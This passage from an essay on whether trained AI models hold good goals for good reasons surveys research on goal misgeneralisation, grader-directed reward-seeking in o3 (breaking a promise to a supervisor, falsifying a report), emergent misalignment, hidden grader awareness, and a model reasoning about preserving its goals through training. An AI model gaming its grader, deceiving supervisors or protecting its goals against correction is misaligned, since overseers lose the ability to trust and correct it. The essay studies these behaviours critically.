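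| Endorsement | Fails, because it has no preferences about its preferences | Passes at every level | Not yet known. It can say that it endorses its goals, but training may have taught it to say so |
| Deliberation about ends | Fails, because it can't consider any end except winning | Fails, because it has nothing to specify or weigh and won't replace its goal on the merits | Can specify and weigh ends in writing. Not yet known whether it can revise its own for reasons |
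| Responsiveness to reasons | Fails, because it would play on even if there were no reason to win | Fails, unless the number of paperclips is itself a good reason | Not yet known in general. The model in the maze went on collecting keys that had no use |

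## What experiments show about the goals of trained models

Most experiments on the goals of AI systems test whether a model learned the goal its developers intended. This leaves open whether the goal is good and whether the model holds it rationally. A model successfully trained to keep people scrolling for as long as possible has the intended goal, but the goal is bad. If the training goes wrong and the model ends up recommending articles that people are glad to have read, it has a good goal that nobody intended. A model that avoids lying only because a scoring program penalizes lies has an aim that is both intended and good, but it would give up that aim if the scoring changed.

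Researchers concentrate on intended goals because they can write down what the developers wanted and compare it with what the model does. Measuring how good a goal is would require agreement on what is worth pursuing. When researchers report that a model pursued the wrong goal, they nearly always mean a goal the developers did not intend.

### Game agents that missed the target

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play simple video games and then changed the games. In CoinRun, a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

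They call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Under their formal definition, the agent must earn little reward in the changed game, and its path τ must be more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a device that isn't pursuing anything:

$$\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

Here R ranges over possible reward functions, and η(R) is how plausible each one is before we observe the agent's behaviour. We can't get η from behaviour alone, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than just moving right, and only further tests favoured "move right".

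Three other games produced similar results:

| Game | What earned reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese, always in the top right corner | The cheese was in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | There was a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
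| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which used up a key, with twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests |

In the maze with the line, whether the agent's goal was wrong depends entirely on what the designers intended, because neither colour nor shape is a better thing to care about. The object that earned reward in training was both yellow and a line, so an agent that cared about either feature would have scored equally well. If the designers wanted it to seek yellow things, it generalised correctly.

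Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense for the agent to collect every one for opening chests. It kept collecting them when it had far more than it could use, much like the language model that collected useless keys in the maze experiment.

Describing each of these agents as having a single goal may be too simple. One component chose moves and another predicted future reward, and in CoinRun the two learned different substitutes for the coin.

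Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines why ordinary training may still miss rarer exceptions. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training that comes within 0.1% of the best possible average may never correct this behavior. Training can instead judge the agent by the levels where it falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In theory this prevents the error, and in grid-world tests, methods designed to do this were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

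Such methods make an agent more likely to learn the goal its designers intended, and they would work equally well if that goal were collecting paperclips.

### Models that side with their grader

Language models can learn the less obvious goal of getting a high score in place of the goal their developers intended. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader checks a model's work, for example by running tests on its code. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to do the task and a model that aims to get a high score behave alike.

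Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. One copy learned that the grader prefers one way of writing lists in code and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If f is one of the two styles, the measure is

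$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{users prefer } f)$$

where each rate comes from the copy with that belief. If the first copy uses style f in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always sided with users would have a negative gap.

The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or realise that it was being tested. They gave the grader and users opposing preferences because a model that learns only which style the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

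The researchers applied the method to four stages in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using versions without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early stages to the late ones, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps among those other three changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to everyone.

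Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believed the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
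|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. It behaved honestly, but neither honesty nor its developers' wishes seems to have been its goal. The same pattern appeared when the model had to choose between falsifying a regulatory report and suffering bad consequences.

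Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose leanings they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests, and the model's average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

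All the evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and on two of the four main sets of tasks the increase was small or uncertain. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect in December 2026, using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might mean only that the model hadn't absorbed the documents, since they had needed many attempts to get their own to work. The warning is reasonable, but it makes their hypothesis harder to refute. They have a good case about o3, but it is too early to say that reinforcement learning generally has this effect.

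### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A habit like running to the right earns reward in one game, whereas working out what the grader wants and doing it earns reward in almost every training environment. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model. It suggests that if training is varied enough, reward-seeking can come to dominate even when the AI rarely reasons that way at the start. In the toy model, the variety needed for this rises by roughly the same factor each time the starting probability of such reasoning falls tenfold.

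Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, aims to replace informal arguments of this kind with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research reports that tests on different models and training pipelines supported the framework. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to expect reward-seeking: it is a simple goal and requires no reasoning about how a high score would serve some other aim. It adds that the same assumptions also make several related goals plausible.

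These explanations show why reward-seeking succeeds, but they give no reason to want reward. Two graders with opposite standards would both encourage it. A civil servant who would serve any government with equal zeal may have a brilliant career, but that doesn't show that any of those governments deserved the service. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence would also give a reward-seeking agent a high score, because it adds up reward over every environment.

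We also don't know whether reward is these models' final goal. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Their measure doesn't distinguish between the two. If approval is only a means, we still don't know the model's final goal and can't judge whether it is rational.

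### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change goals that nobody meant to change. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one narrow kind, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, by fine-tuning it on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on a separate honesty test also fell, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

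The researchers then tried to repair the model by steering it, which means adding a chosen pattern to its internal activations as it runs. The pattern represented honesty and came from the model as it was before the bad training. Depending on the method, honesty rose to 79.4% or 74.6%, well above where it had started. The rate of misaligned answers fell, but only to 24.2% or 20.8%. Steering the model towards honesty also improved its other behaviour, so these traits seem to be connected. But they can't be a single trait, because more than a fifth of the answers were still misaligned when the model was more honest than it had ever been.

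People's values are often connected by reasons. Someone who loses their religious faith may change their mind about divorce, Sunday trading and what to do with their savings, because these views all rested on the same belief. If models' values were connected in this way, changing one should also change others with the same justification, but not the rest.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning does broad but uneven damage to a model's alignment. The model's internal activations when it read a question before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in fairly similar directions for the training examples and for unrelated questions. This suggests that bad behaviour spreads between situations the model already represents as alike, without the model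 reasoning from one value to another. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that represented why certain acts are wrong might show the same overlap.

Good behaviour can spread as well. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. But if good and bad traits both spread from narrow training, a trait's spread isn't evidence that the model saw a reason for it.

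Inoculation prompting offers slightly better evidence that explanations matter. Developers who expect a model to learn some bad behaviour, such as cheating on tests, tell it during training that the behaviour is allowed. The model still learns to cheat, but it's less likely to behave badly in other ways, perhaps because cheating with permission is a way of following instructions. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes this as attributing the behaviour to a different motive, so that training doesn't strengthen the harmful one. Puria also warns that nobody can yet tell in advance whether this will work, and that training might instead strengthen reward-seeking but tie it to particular circumstances. Højmark and colleagues also describe the technique as only a partial remedy.

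### Stated reasons and actual choices

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning does not always show why they act. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning the grader. They also cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

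A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals more than its action. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users over the grader and explained that graders would reward this. It would have appeared loyal to users if the test had recorded only its choice.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally seemed to reason about its own goals. Without prompting, GLM-5.3 considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. Its reasoning sometimes included the question of what kind of agent it wanted to be. If this reasoning guides what the model does, the model has something like second-order preferences. In these examples, it seemed to regard the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. But a model with bad goals could use the same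 reasoning to preserve them, by behaving well until training ended. Bostrom called the motive to preserve one's current goals "goal-content integrity".

Transcripts like these are weaker evidence than the experiment with invented documents, because changing a belief and seeing the behaviour change shows what the behaviour depended on. That experiment is a version of the test of responsiveness to reasons, and o3 was highly responsive to one consideration, what the grader would reward. None of these studies tested whether a model could tell a good argument against one of its final goals from an equally fluent bad one.

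### Training with reasons

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of what it calls a constitution, a long document about the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. According to Fortune (2026), the company was moving away from training the model on a simple list of principles and wanted to teach it why it should act in certain ways. A spokesperson said that a model has to understand broad principles to exercise good judgement in new situations.

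Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that it tries to explain its reasoning because it wants Claude "to understand and ideally agree". It compares Claude to an experienced professional whom an employer trusts to use judgement instead of following a checklist. It keeps some absolute rules, and considers firm rules best when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. It uses "good values" to mean care and ethical motivation together with practical wisdom, rather than a fixed set of correct values.

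This is an attempt to produce a model that has the intended goals and holds them for reasons. If it worked, the model could notice when a rule no longer served its purpose, as a committee set up to save a hospital should notice when the hospital is safe. But a model can learn a justification the same way it learns a rule. Training on a text that gives reasons for honesty could make a model honest, make it good at explaining why honesty matters, or do both without connecting the two.

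*Character training side effects* measures the effects of training models on written constitutions, though not on Anthropic's. It tests every combination of three kinds of training and three kinds of prompt to see how much training and prompting each contribute to a model's scores. A model trained on a "loving" constitution kept its character better under different prompts than the same model trained on a misaligned constitution. Simply putting a constitution in the prompt had a similar effect to training, with somewhat stronger side effects.

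The loving character was more stable, perhaps because the original model already leaned towards kindness, so that one kind of training worked with its existing habits and the other against them. This is a simpler explanation than that good values have better reasons behind them. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. Isolating it would require two models trained on the same values, one with the reasons and one with filler of equal length, and preferably a third whose constitution defended those values with bad arguments. If all three behaved alike in unfamiliar situations, the reasons would have made no difference.

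### Responding to a reason or reciting it

Developers might train an assistant to ask before deleting files, and explain to it that deletion can't be undone. The assistant then asks reliably, and gives that explanation when asked why. Its behaviour could come from a trained habit with a memorised justification, a desire to please the grader, or a response to the reason itself. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help separate these possibilities if researchers changed the model's beliefs about the files as well as its beliefs about the grader.

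| New belief | A habit | Reward-seeking | A response to the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files can now be recovered, but the grader still rewards asking | Asks as before | Asks as before | Asks less often |
| Deletion is still permanent, but the grader no longer rewards asking | Asks as before | Asks less often | Asks as before |

A real model's behavior would probably reflect a mixture of these factors, and the size of each change would indicate how much each factor contributed. The test should also include other irreversible actions that never came up in training, such as sending an email or wiring money. A model that understood the reason for asking should ask before these too. Testers should also check that it still asks before permanent deletion when someone offers a confident but irrelevant argument for not asking.

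A model that passed might have learned only a more complicated habit, that of asking whenever something is irreversible. Training alone doesn't show this, because people also learn what to treat as a reason from parents and teachers, and we don't conclude that they are reciting. It would count against the model if its behaviour followed the wording of the explanation, or the grader's approval, when either conflicted with the fact that deletion is permanent.

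Asking before deleting is only a means of protecting people's work, so even an instrumentalist could accept this test. A test for a final goal, such as caring about those people at all, is harder to design. Researchers could change a model's beliefs about whether some creature can suffer and see whether the model still tries to protect it from pain. If the model's concern followed the capacity to suffer in unfamiliar cases, whatever the grader rewarded, that would be good evidence that its concern depends on that capacity. The experimenters would still have to judge for themselves whether it should.
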